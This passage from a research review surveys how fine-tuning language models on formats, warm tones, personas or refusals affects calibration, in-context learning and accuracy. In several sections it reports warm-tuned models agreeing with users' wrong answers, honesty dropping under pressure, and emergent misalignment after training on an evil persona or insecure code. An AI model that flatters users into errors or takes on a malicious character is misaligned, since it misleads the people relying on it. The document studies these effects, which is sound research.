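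The experiment may have missed a real effect. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance weakened the result. Training also rewarded confident wording, but the test measured token probabilities, so the model could have started to sound more certain without any change in its ECE. The trivia model is not a strict neutral control, because it learned from different data by a different method.

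The nearest evidence on tone comes from *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned a Mistral 7B chat model on texts with different framings, such as authoritative, emotional or sensationalist. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, stayed near 55% in every version. Confidence in correct answers fell from 81% in the baseline to 71% or 66% with emotional framing, depending on the setting. Emotional text therefore made the model less overconfident, while sensationalist text changed little. The model was always only 3 or 4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The experiment varied the tone of the training texts and did not train the model to reply warmly.

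Ibrahim and colleagues found more factual errors in their warm models, but *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth was the cause. Either way, error rates alone don't show whether calibration changed, because a model that makes more mistakes and also expresses more doubt could be as well calibrated as before.

Persona training may change what a model writes much more than what it represents internally. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to play a character adopted its identity 98.4% of the time. But in Llama 3.3 70B, the internal representations of falsehoods believed in the character's era moved only slightly toward those of true statements. A persona might likewise change stated confidence while leaving token probabilities mostly intact, but these measurements don't cover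 confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), prompts describing low conscientiousness or high neuroticism reduced overconfidence, though fine-tuning on the same traits may not have the same effect.

The evidence on refusals comes only from finished models. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models refuse to answer when given inadequate documents. Their stated confidence was better calibrated when they refused (ECE of 0.23 to 0.52) than when they answered (0.41 to 0.58). More than 73% of predictions had maximum confidence, although accuracy was between 40% and 69%. A before-and-after test of refusal training would need to report AUROC as well as ECE, because a model that already reports maximum confidence so often has little room to become more overconfident.

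## What happens to in-context learning after training on one format?

A few hundred steps of training on one output format can stop a model from following the examples in its prompt. The clearest demonstration, from 2022, trained a base model to answer only "True" or "False". In experiments, newer models lose less of their ability to learn from examples but often become much worse at following instructions.

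In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. A very short prompt can be enough:

```
cedar → 5
oak → 3
willow →
```

The prompt doesn't state the task, but a capable model can infer that each number counts the letters in a word, and write 6. Researchers also use "in-context" for answering from a supplied passage, such as finding the winner's name in a race report, and for following an instruction, such as "reply in lowercase". A model can get worse at any of these while keeping the others, so a reported fall in "in-context ability" is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the test measured.

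### Answering "True" to a trivia question

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter base model from Google. The training task, RTE, gives the model two sentences and asks whether one follows from the other, with "True" or "False" as the answer. During training, the researchers tested the model on trivia questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to a prompt for German translations were also "True" or "False". The fine-tuned model also answered "True" when asked to summarize a report on the Italian Grand Prix.

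The researchers call this format specialization. The model answers every prompt in whatever form the training answers shared, such as their length, language or set of permitted words.

Specialization happens early because every training example teaches the same format, while what the examples teach about content varies. Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random so that only the format could be learned. At the start of training, the shuffled and real data pushed the weights in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 1), because the model was mostly learning to write "True" or "False". By step 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 as the model learned which answer was right.

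If this explanation is correct, a model should keep its other abilities when the format is learned outside its weights. The researchers tested this with a two-stage method called ProMoT. They first froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a short run of numerical vectors that sits in front of the input and acts like extra words. Then they froze the soft prompt, left it in place and trained the model. Because the soft prompt already supplied the format, this second stage could mainly train the model on content. For tasks with a different format, they removed the soft prompt.

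| Test, with one example in the prompt | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage, soft prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact answers | 17.6% | 0.15% | 17.6% |
| WebQuestions, exact answers | 9.7% | 0.05% | 11.1% |
| English to German, overlap with a reference translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries, overlap with a reference summary | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| CB, another entailment test | 46.4% | 73.2% | 66.1% |

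The two-stage model also did slightly better on RTE (92.8% against 92.1%), so it didn't keep its other skills by learning RTE less well. Standard fine-tuning improved the score on CB, where the answers have a similar form. Because of that gain, the normalized average over all eight tests fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, although six of the eight scores dropped to almost zero.

Three further comparisons suggest that ProMoT works because of the order of training. TriviaQA scores stayed below 1% when the researchers trained the soft prompt and the model together, when they used a fixed random soft prompt, and when they replaced the soft prompt with a worked example before every training question. Seeing examples during training evidently doesn't teach a model to use them if the right answer always has the same form.

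The protection was incomplete. German translation recovered only half its score, and after ProMoT training on English-to-French translation, the news summary score fell from 6.4 to 1.5. A soft prompt may miss part of the format or capture more than the format. The experiment also shows how to avoid the loss, which is a separate question from whether a damaged model still has the ability.

### Newer models

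In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) found a similar loss in OLMo 1B, a small open base model, using four examples per prompt. After fine-tuning on classification, the model scored 61.4% lower on average on tasks such as writing summaries. After fine-tuning on writing tasks, its classification scores barely changed. This difference is partly because the researchers used option scoring for classification, so a model couldn't fail by writing the wrong kind of answer. The base model's classification scores were also already near chance, so they had little room to fall.

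Modern chat models are trained on thousands of formats, and general instruction tuning leaves much of their in-context learning intact. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes examples that elicit an ability the model already has, such as three countries listed with their capitals, from examples that provide new information. One person's answers to earlier survey questions are new information, and the model must use them to revise its predictions about that person's next answer.

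Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, giving each chat model the best of three prompt layouts. In 24 comparisons across eight tests of general ability, the chat version was significantly more accurate in eight and less accurate in two. On tasks that depend on new information, it was less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. Some of these losses are small, such as Gemma's drop from 42.1% to 40.4% on one set of personal survey answers. The probabilities that Gemma and Qwen gave to the correct answers worsened in every comparison, but that measure also penalizes overconfidence, which instruction tuning is known to cause. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning creates expectations too strong for a few examples to shift, though they did not test this.

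Current models also remain sensitive to the format of a question. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) tested the same questions in four answer formats and found that models could answer a question correctly in one format and fail in another. Training GLM4 and Llama 3.1 on several formats made them more consistent, and extra multiple-choice training alone could not explain the gain. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models did best on GSM8K and IFEval when the test prompt had the same format as the training prompts, though not on HumanEval. If a developer tests with a different prompt format, the score may therefore reflect the format mismatch as well as the model's skill.

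Among narrow behaviors, using a fixed output format is the most similar to the true-or-false experiment. Training on friendly replies should push a model less strongly toward a single form of answer, because the replies share a style but differ in length and content. This is an inference from how format specialization works, since these experiments did not include a tone dataset.

### How fine-tuning can disable the use of examples

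Format specialization describes a failure in the model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) offer an account of what may go wrong in the attention layers, which the model uses to draw on earlier parts of the prompt. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each part gets, and the value matrix determines what information the model takes from it.

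They analyzed a simplified version, linear attention, on a task simple enough to solve exactly. Each example pairs an input $x_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, with an answer $y_i = \theta^\top x_i$ plus some noise. The hidden list $\theta$ defines the task. The prompt contains $n$ examples and then a new input $x$ whose answer the model must predict. In matrix form, the layer computes

$$f(Z) = Z + \frac{1}{n+1}\,V Z Z^\top Q Z$$

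where $Z$ holds the whole prompt, $V$ is the value matrix and $Q$ combines the query and key matrices. Without the terms that are zero in all the solutions below, the prediction is a weighted average:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \underbrace{\left(q + x_i^\top A\, x\right)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\left(u^\top x_i + c\,y_i\right)}_{\text{information taken}}$$

The weight depends on $Q$ through $q$ and $A$, and the information taken depends on $V$ through $u$ and $c$. The new input is the last item in the sum, with its unknown answer set to zero.

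Pretraining on many random tasks gives $q = 0$, $u = 0$, $c$ close to 1, and an $A$ that gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new input. The model can then solve any task of this kind if it is given enough examples, but it always predicts zero if it is given none.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on one task, $\theta_0$, using prompts without examples. If training can change all the parameters, an optimal solution stores $\theta_0$ in $u$ and sets $A$ to zero. The model then answers perfectly when the prompt has no examples. But when a prompt contains examples, the model gives them all the same weight, whatever the new input is. With 20 examples, the new input is only one of 21 equally weighted items. The prediction moves toward zero as the number of examples grows, even on the task the model was trained for.

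Freezing $Q$ prevents this because $A$ keeps its pretrained value. The model stores a small copy of $\theta_0$ in $u$, which improves its answers when the prompt has no examples and biases them only slightly when it does.

Developers could also add a few-shot loss, which trains the model on prompts containing examples of $\theta_0$. This training lowers $c$ a little to cancel the stored bias. The cancellation is exact for $\theta_0$ but wrong for other tasks, and worst for the opposite task, $-\theta_0$. The table gives the error beyond unavoidable noise for $d = 5$, as a percentage of the error from always predicting zero. The last two columns assume unlimited examples.

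| What training changes | Trained task, no examples | Trained task, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained model) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All attention parameters | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Value matrix only | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| Value matrix, with a few-shot loss | 22% | 0% | 5% |

This analysis leaves out the many layers, nonlinear attention and other components of real language models. To see whether the pattern holds in a real model, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, then tested it with and without seven examples in the prompt.

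| Matrices trained | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, seven examples | Science and mathematics, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 66.1% | 66.7% |
| Key only | 66.4% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| Value only | 70.2% | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Value only, with a few-shot loss | 69.6% | 68.4% | 65.3% |

Some of these results fit the theory. Training all three matrices reduced seven-example accuracy more than training the value matrix alone, and the few-shot loss helped slightly on humanities but hurt science and mathematics. Other results don't fit. Training only the key matrix preserved seven-example accuracy best, although the theory attributes the harm to the query and key matrices. (That model also gained only 2.8 points on humanities without examples, less than half the gain of any other model in the table.) The value-only model did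 worse with examples than without them, whereas the theory predicts that examples should still help. The test had only 1,000 questions across four subject groups, so gaps of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence. Restricting LoRA to the value matrix is reasonable to try, but a developer would still need to check the result.

### A nutrition model that finds carbohydrates in a greeting

Fine-tuning can also make a model ignore written instructions in its prompt. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports this in the same nutrition models that stopped replying in users' languages. If an input is unrelated to food, their prompt instructs them to say so and enter zero for every nutrient. When the researchers replaced the meal descriptions with unrelated requests, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of them as unrelated to food before fine-tuning and 10.7% afterwards. For most of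 the rest, the fine-tuned model invented a nutritional estimate.

The training data consisted of meal descriptions, so a model could ignore this instruction without making a training error. The test also used the training prompt with only the description changed, so it shows how the model handles an odd request in the familiar format. The same model might handle that request better in an ordinary chat.

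On questions that combine a mathematics problem with a format constraint, the average accuracy of the eight models tuned on mathematics rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but their score for meeting the constraints fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One model found the right polynomial remainder but wrote it with a capital R when the question required lowercase.

The remedy in the paper's title needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the question first, then the original model receives the question and that answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The next table compares this method with simpler setups, using averages over the three nutrition models.

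| Model that writes the final answer | Extra text in its prompt | Error on English meals | Acknowledges non-food requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 35.3 | 98.8% |
| Original | Its own first answer | 36.6 | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned | None | 16.4 | 22.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Its own first answer | 17.3 | 17.9% |
| Original | The fine-tuned model's answer | 18.4 | 98.0% |

The original model used the good estimates and rejected the invented ones. A second attempt with the same instructions did not help the fine-tuned model, so the extra instructions alone can't explain the improvement. Attention measurements also support this. When the request described a meal, 37% of a Gemma model's attention went to the supplied answer, compared with 15% when it did not.

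The method also worked across unrelated models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an error of 17.4 on its own and 14.1 with answers from a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose own error was 16.5. Gemini must therefore have combined Qwen's answers with its own predictions instead of copying them.

The fine-tuned model can thus pass what it learned to another model as ordinary text. The result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model can still recognize a non-food request, because the original model does the recognizing. A developer who keeps the original model can have most of both skills, but has to run two models for each request.

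### Examples, passages and instructions

None of these experiments tests all three in-context abilities on the same models, but two measure both reading and instruction following. In the results given earlier from CapTrack, the framework by Thede and colleagues, legal training lowered Llama's instruction following more than its comprehension of supplied passages. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuning eight models on code lowered their score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, from 75.0% to 45.1%. Their score on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, fell from 95.9% to 62.2%. Reading fell by slightly more percentage points, but instruction following lost a larger share of its starting score.

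Reading comprehension probably held up better after the legal training because that data included questions about passages, while tuning on code gives a model little such practice. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in common open instruction datasets require the model to use supplied text. Models tuned on such data became worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The researchers attribute this to attention shifting away from the user's text rather than to a loss of the ability to retrieve information.

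Instruction following may be vulnerable because models learn it late in training. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning chat models on new facts lowered IFEval scores by about 8 to 15 points, while MMLU and GPQA scores barely changed. Skills that post-training had improved more also fell more after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Sun and Dredze report that fine-tuning left instruction following intact, but they tested whether a model could still do its task when the instruction was reworded, which is easier than obeying an unfamiliar constraint.

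Models have even more trouble following instructions that contradict their training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding one side of a cultural value, such as individual choice over the needs of the group. When instructed to answer from the other side, all three models could do so at first but became steadily worse as training continued, and by the end Llama almost never succeeded. The loss appeared first in the multiple-choice format. Some partly trained models no longer chose the opposing option but could still argue for it in their own words, though that ability also declined with more training.

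The models could mostly no longer identify which option matched the instruction, so only a small share of the failures came from identifying the right option and not choosing it. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama models to identify the matching option, the rates of identifying it and of following the instruction both rose from near zero to more than 90%, and the models largely kept the default view they had learned. The identification questions were worded similarly to the test instructions, so some of the improvement may come from practice on a nearly identical task.

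## What do a warm tone and a persona cost?

Training a model to sound warm can lead it to make more factual errors in its written answers while its scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely change. Researchers disagree about whether the warmth causes this. In three 8-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on similar conversations without warm rewriting lowered factual and mathematics scores about as much as warm fine-tuning did, and sometimes more. Warmth and fine-tuning itself probably both have an effect, but on different tests. Training models on malicious personas or insecure code has also left MMLU scores almost unchanged, even where open-ended answers deteriorated badly.

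### More errors in a warmer voice

Ibrahim and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Nature* in April 2026. They tested each model before and after training it to be warmer, using 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if a relative were ill), plus 125 prompts about disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

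Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, so the relative increase in errors was about 60%. In one example from Ibrahim and colleagues, most models correctly dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

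The researchers then gave each question an extra sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or what was at stake. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The table shows how much the warm models' error rate exceeded the original models'.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
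|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| What is at stake | 7.4 |
| Any comment on the relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was widest when users were sad or mistaken. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that models learn from human writing in which warm language often goes with avoiding disagreement.

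On standard tests, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. It kept its score on GSM8K. If it started near the 69% on MMLU that other researchers measured for the same chat model, it lost about a fifth of its score above chance. The only clear loss on these two tests was in knowledge, contrary to the common claim that mathematics degrades first. Some of that loss could come from answers the scoring program failed to read.

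Shorter replies account for little of the rise in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, but the increase was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment is imperfect because part of a warm reply is reassurance, so it may contain less explanation than an original reply of the same length.

#### The cold control

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on the cold, concise replies described earlier. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were significantly more accurate than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. In the first version of the study, released in 2025, this control covered only two models, and the figure was about 90%.

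The result makes it unlikely that the conversations or the training process alone caused the errors in these three models. But comparing warm models with cold ones may exaggerate the harm from warmth. Cold training made Llama 70B slightly more accurate, so a direct style may help with factual questions and hide some damage from fine-tuning. The cold and warm GPT-4o models were also trained at different learning rates. The control did not include Llama 8B, the one model whose MMLU score fell.

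### The same source of conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues responded to the 2025 version in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection of ChatGPT logs and trained three chat models on three versions of the replies:

- The original ChatGPT replies, which serve as a neutral control.
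- Warm replies, rewritten with the prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues used.
- Adaptive replies, with a direct tone for facts, mathematics and code, a firm one for corrections, a professional one for high-stakes topics, and a warm one for emotional messages.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on four of the 11 tests. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen3 8B trained to reason at length before answering.

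| Test | Model | Before | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 8B | 83 | 84 | 80 | 91 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 82 | 55 | 59 | 65 |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 44 | 47 | 49 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3 8B | 76 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
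| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 8B | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |

Training on the original replies lowered GSM8K scores by 14 points in Llama and 27 in DeepSeek. The neutral control scored below the warm model in seven of the 12 comparisons and tied with it in two. Warmth is not necessary for these losses. Qwen3's coding score, for example, fell by 12 or 13 points regardless of tone.

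The researchers blame distribution shift. The training data consists of multi-turn conversations, while most of the tests are single factual or reasoning questions. In the abstract, the researchers call this shift the root cause, but they did not vary it separately in this experiment. In the body of the paper, they conclude more cautiously that both the shift and the tone contribute.

The skills that degraded most varied by model. After training on the original replies, Llama lost 38% of its TruthfulQA score above chance (50% here, because each question has two options) and 36% of its GSM8K score. Qwen3 lost 28% of its TruthfulQA score above chance and 17% of its coding score, but nothing in mathematics. DeepSeek lost 33% in mathematics and 29% on trivia, but almost nothing in coding.

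#### What the mathematics scores measure

The GSM8K prompt asked for a bare number in JSON, which probably explains why Llama started at 39%, about half the 77.8% it scored in the value-rating experiment described earlier. A more detailed system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) raised the untrained model's score to 65%. Shi and colleagues suggest that it helped the model organize its reasoning. Adding an emotional sentence to 200 of the problems raised the untrained model's score from 44% to 55%. If wording alone can move the score this much, a fall of 14 points is weak evidence that Llama got worse at arithmetic.

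DeepSeek's fall from 82% to 55% is harder to dismiss. It may have happened because the model normally works through a problem at length, and ordinary ChatGPT replies contain no such reasoning for it to copy. The study did not test this explanation.

### Can both results be right?

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
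|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
| Weight updates | About 200 in the open models | About 500 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three, all with 8 billion parameters |
| Control | Cold rewrites by GPT-4o, in the three larger models listed above | Original ChatGPT replies, in all three models |
| GSM8K | Models told to reason first | Models asked for a bare number |
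| TruthfulQA and TriviaQA | Written answers marked by GPT-4o | A choice of two options, and an exact match with the reference answer |

The second experiment used a larger dataset and smaller models, which makes general damage from fine-tuning more likely. The prompts could also explain why mathematics scores fell in only one of the experiments, since a model that has learned to skip its working may still solve a problem when told to reason first.

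Neither control isolates the effect of warmth. GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies, so that comparison keeps the writer the same but changes one style to another. The neutral replies have no added style, but ChatGPT wrote them, so any benefit from GPT-4o's rewriting could offset some of the harm from warmth. A stricter control would have GPT-4o rewrite the same replies without changing their tone.

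The neutral control also doesn't show that warmth is harmless. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen3 each scored 4 points lower with warm replies than with the originals, close to the average loss of 4.9 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on the same test. DeepSeek scored 9 points higher with warm replies. Exact-match scoring adds uncertainty because a warm model may paraphrase a correct answer and get no credit.

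Sycophancy results are even harder to compare. Shi and colleagues used a test in which the user expresses an opinion and the model chooses an answer. Before fine-tuning, all three models already chose the user's answer more than 93% of the time, so warmth could not have made them much more agreeable. Many of the test's questions concern politics or philosophy, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had users suggest answers that were plainly wrong.

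The test prompt may also have hidden some of the effect. On 10 of the 11 tests, the base Llama model's scores match its scores under a system prompt that forbade emotional language and supportive comments. If the fine-tuned models answered under the same prompt, the warm ones were under instructions to avoid the tone they had been trained to use.

#### Warmth without training

Experiments without fine-tuning give better evidence that warmth itself can reduce accuracy, because distribution shift in fine-tuning data can't explain any losses they find. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five system prompts of increasing warmth, and its GSM8K score fell at every step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. The warmest prompt, taken from Ibrahim and colleagues, also lowered the model's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%.

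The same prompt raised Llama's GSM8K score to 65% but cut its score on written medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm system prompts reduced accuracy, though less consistently than fine-tuning did. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the losses reached 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B.

Limiting when the model is warm may avoid much of this. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm only on emotional topics kept its GSM8K score at 90.4% and produced the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested, 74.6%. But it also made the model less empathetic in replies to mental-health questions, where warmth was wanted.

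Together, the experiments suggest that a developer who fine-tunes a small model on thousands of ordinary conversations should expect some losses whatever the tone. Warmth can add further errors, especially when a user is sad or wrong. Shi and colleagues did not test for these further errors in the models they trained on the conversations, so their results do little to challenge this part of the earlier finding.

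### Training data that resembles the tests

If distribution shift causes the damage, training data closer to the tests should reduce it. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 questions from ten sources, including mathematics, logic, medicine, safety and counseling. GPT-4o answered every question twice, in a warm tone for one version of the dataset and in a tone suited to the source for the other. The table shows the change from the original model, in points.

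| Test | Llama, warm | Llama, adaptive | Qwen3, warm | Qwen3, adaptive | DeepSeek, warm | DeepSeek, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1 | +2 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval | +7 | −11 | −2 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | +1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | −4 |

Most of the losses disappeared, including DeepSeek's 27-point fall in mathematics. But the GSM8K result partly reflects practice, because the dataset includes 900 problems from GSM8K's training set and another 350 adapted from them. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA are more informative because none of the ten sources matches them, and scores on both also held up well. Code had no matching source either, and the adaptive Llama model's coding score fell by 11 points.

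The smaller dataset could explain some of the improvement, because it led to only about 150 weight updates instead of 500. Training on 4,803 of the original conversations would have separated the effect of the dataset's size from the effect of its content.

The warm version may also have done less damage because it changed the models' tone less. CounselBench scores the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. Warm training on the conversations had raised the score by 0.81 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen3 and 0.94 in DeepSeek. With the new dataset, the changes were +0.14, −0.39 and +0.09. The researchers caution that the test contains only 100 distinct questions.

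The warm models that Shi and colleagues tested did not show the special weakness with emotional users that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions from ten tests. The added sentences lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by 4 points in the original Llama and 5 in the warm one, and by 4 in the original DeepSeek and 1 in the warm one.

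### Rewarding empathy

Reinforcement learning can also make a model warmer. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 emotional messages. For each message, the model wrote an analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. A second model rewarded it for understanding the user and responding with care, with less weight on the reply's quality and length.

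| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CounselBench (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| GSM8K | 87% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 45% | 49% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |

Mathematics and code held steady or improved, while factual recall lost 6 points, about a sixth of its starting score. Honesty also fell 6 points on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Here too, the losses were in different capabilities from those the common claim predicts. The result comes from a single training run with no neutral control, so it can't show whether rewarding empathy caused the losses. It does show that a model can become measurably more empathetic without getting worse at mathematics or code.

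### Malicious characters and insecure code

Some researchers train models on harmful material to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. When they check these models for lost capabilities, they find that a model's character can change considerably without affecting its knowledge scores.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version used answers that GPT-5 wrote in the voice of an openly evil assistant, and another used incorrect advice with no such character. Training on the evil assistant's answers barely changed MMLU scores, while training on incorrect advice lowered them across subject areas in both models.

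This suggests that false content lowers knowledge scores more than a change of character does. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the incorrect advice came from an existing dataset and may differ from the evil answers in other ways. The MMLU results also don't show whether mathematical working or code changed. For developers, the accuracy of persona examples may matter more than how extreme the persona is.

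Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested four large models they had trained to write insecure code. None showed a statistically detectable loss on MMLU, but the test had 228 questions and could easily miss a small loss. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B scored about 2.3 points lower, and Qwen3.5-397B scored higher. The researchers also trained a control version of each model on secure code.

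Open-ended answers told a different story. GPT-4o rated the coherence of 240 replies from each version on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

Qwen3-235B became about half as coherent after either kind of training, so harmful content can't be the main reason for the drop. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered most of the open-ended prompts with code, whichever dataset it was trained on, so Costa and Vicente left it out of their main analysis. This resembles the format specialization described earlier. MMLU didn't reveal the loss of coherence in the Qwen models because its prompt required only a single letter, which every fine-tuned model in the main analysis could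 still produce.

The models also became worse at playing a consistent character. Costa and Vicente had each model answer 30 moral questions in the role of 100 different people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and repeated every question ten times. Their measure of consistency, which is the inverse of the average spread in repeated answers, fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss occurred even with harmless training data. All three versions of GPT-4o scored 100% on a simple task that required looking up numbers in a table and replying in the same format, so the loss wasn't a general failure to follow instructions, at least in that model.

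## What does refusal training cost?

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can halve its scores on mathematics and science tests, even with only 1,000 examples. Most of this loss seems to come from the form of the examples and from how freely training can change the weights. Other ways of teaching the same behavior lower the scores by a few points or not at all.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers make one by training a chat model on long worked solutions or with reinforcement learning (RL). This often makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests, so developers may add refusal training afterwards. The refusal training lowers reasoning accuracy, an effect that Huang, Hu and colleagues named the "safety tax" (*Safety Tax*, 2025).

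The DirectRefusal dataset pairs every harmful request with the same line of thinking, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. Because the dataset contains no harmless requests, a model could fit it equally well by learning to think briefly about harmful requests only or about everything. In the second case, the model would attempt a competition problem with one line of reasoning.

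Thinking less can also make a model safer without further training. When Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, forced a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to skip its thinking, its share of safe answers to a set of forbidden requests rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and found that the share of harmful final answers was 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points higher with it on. Training on one-line refusals may therefore make models safer partly by suppressing the thinking they need for mathematics.

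### Short refusals and long ones

Huang and colleagues tested this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They fully fine-tuned two versions, each for five passes over 1,000 examples. One used DirectRefusal, and the other used harmful requests from Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain dataset, whose examples include long reasoning before the response. The table gives percentages.

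| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short refusals | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After long reasoning | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

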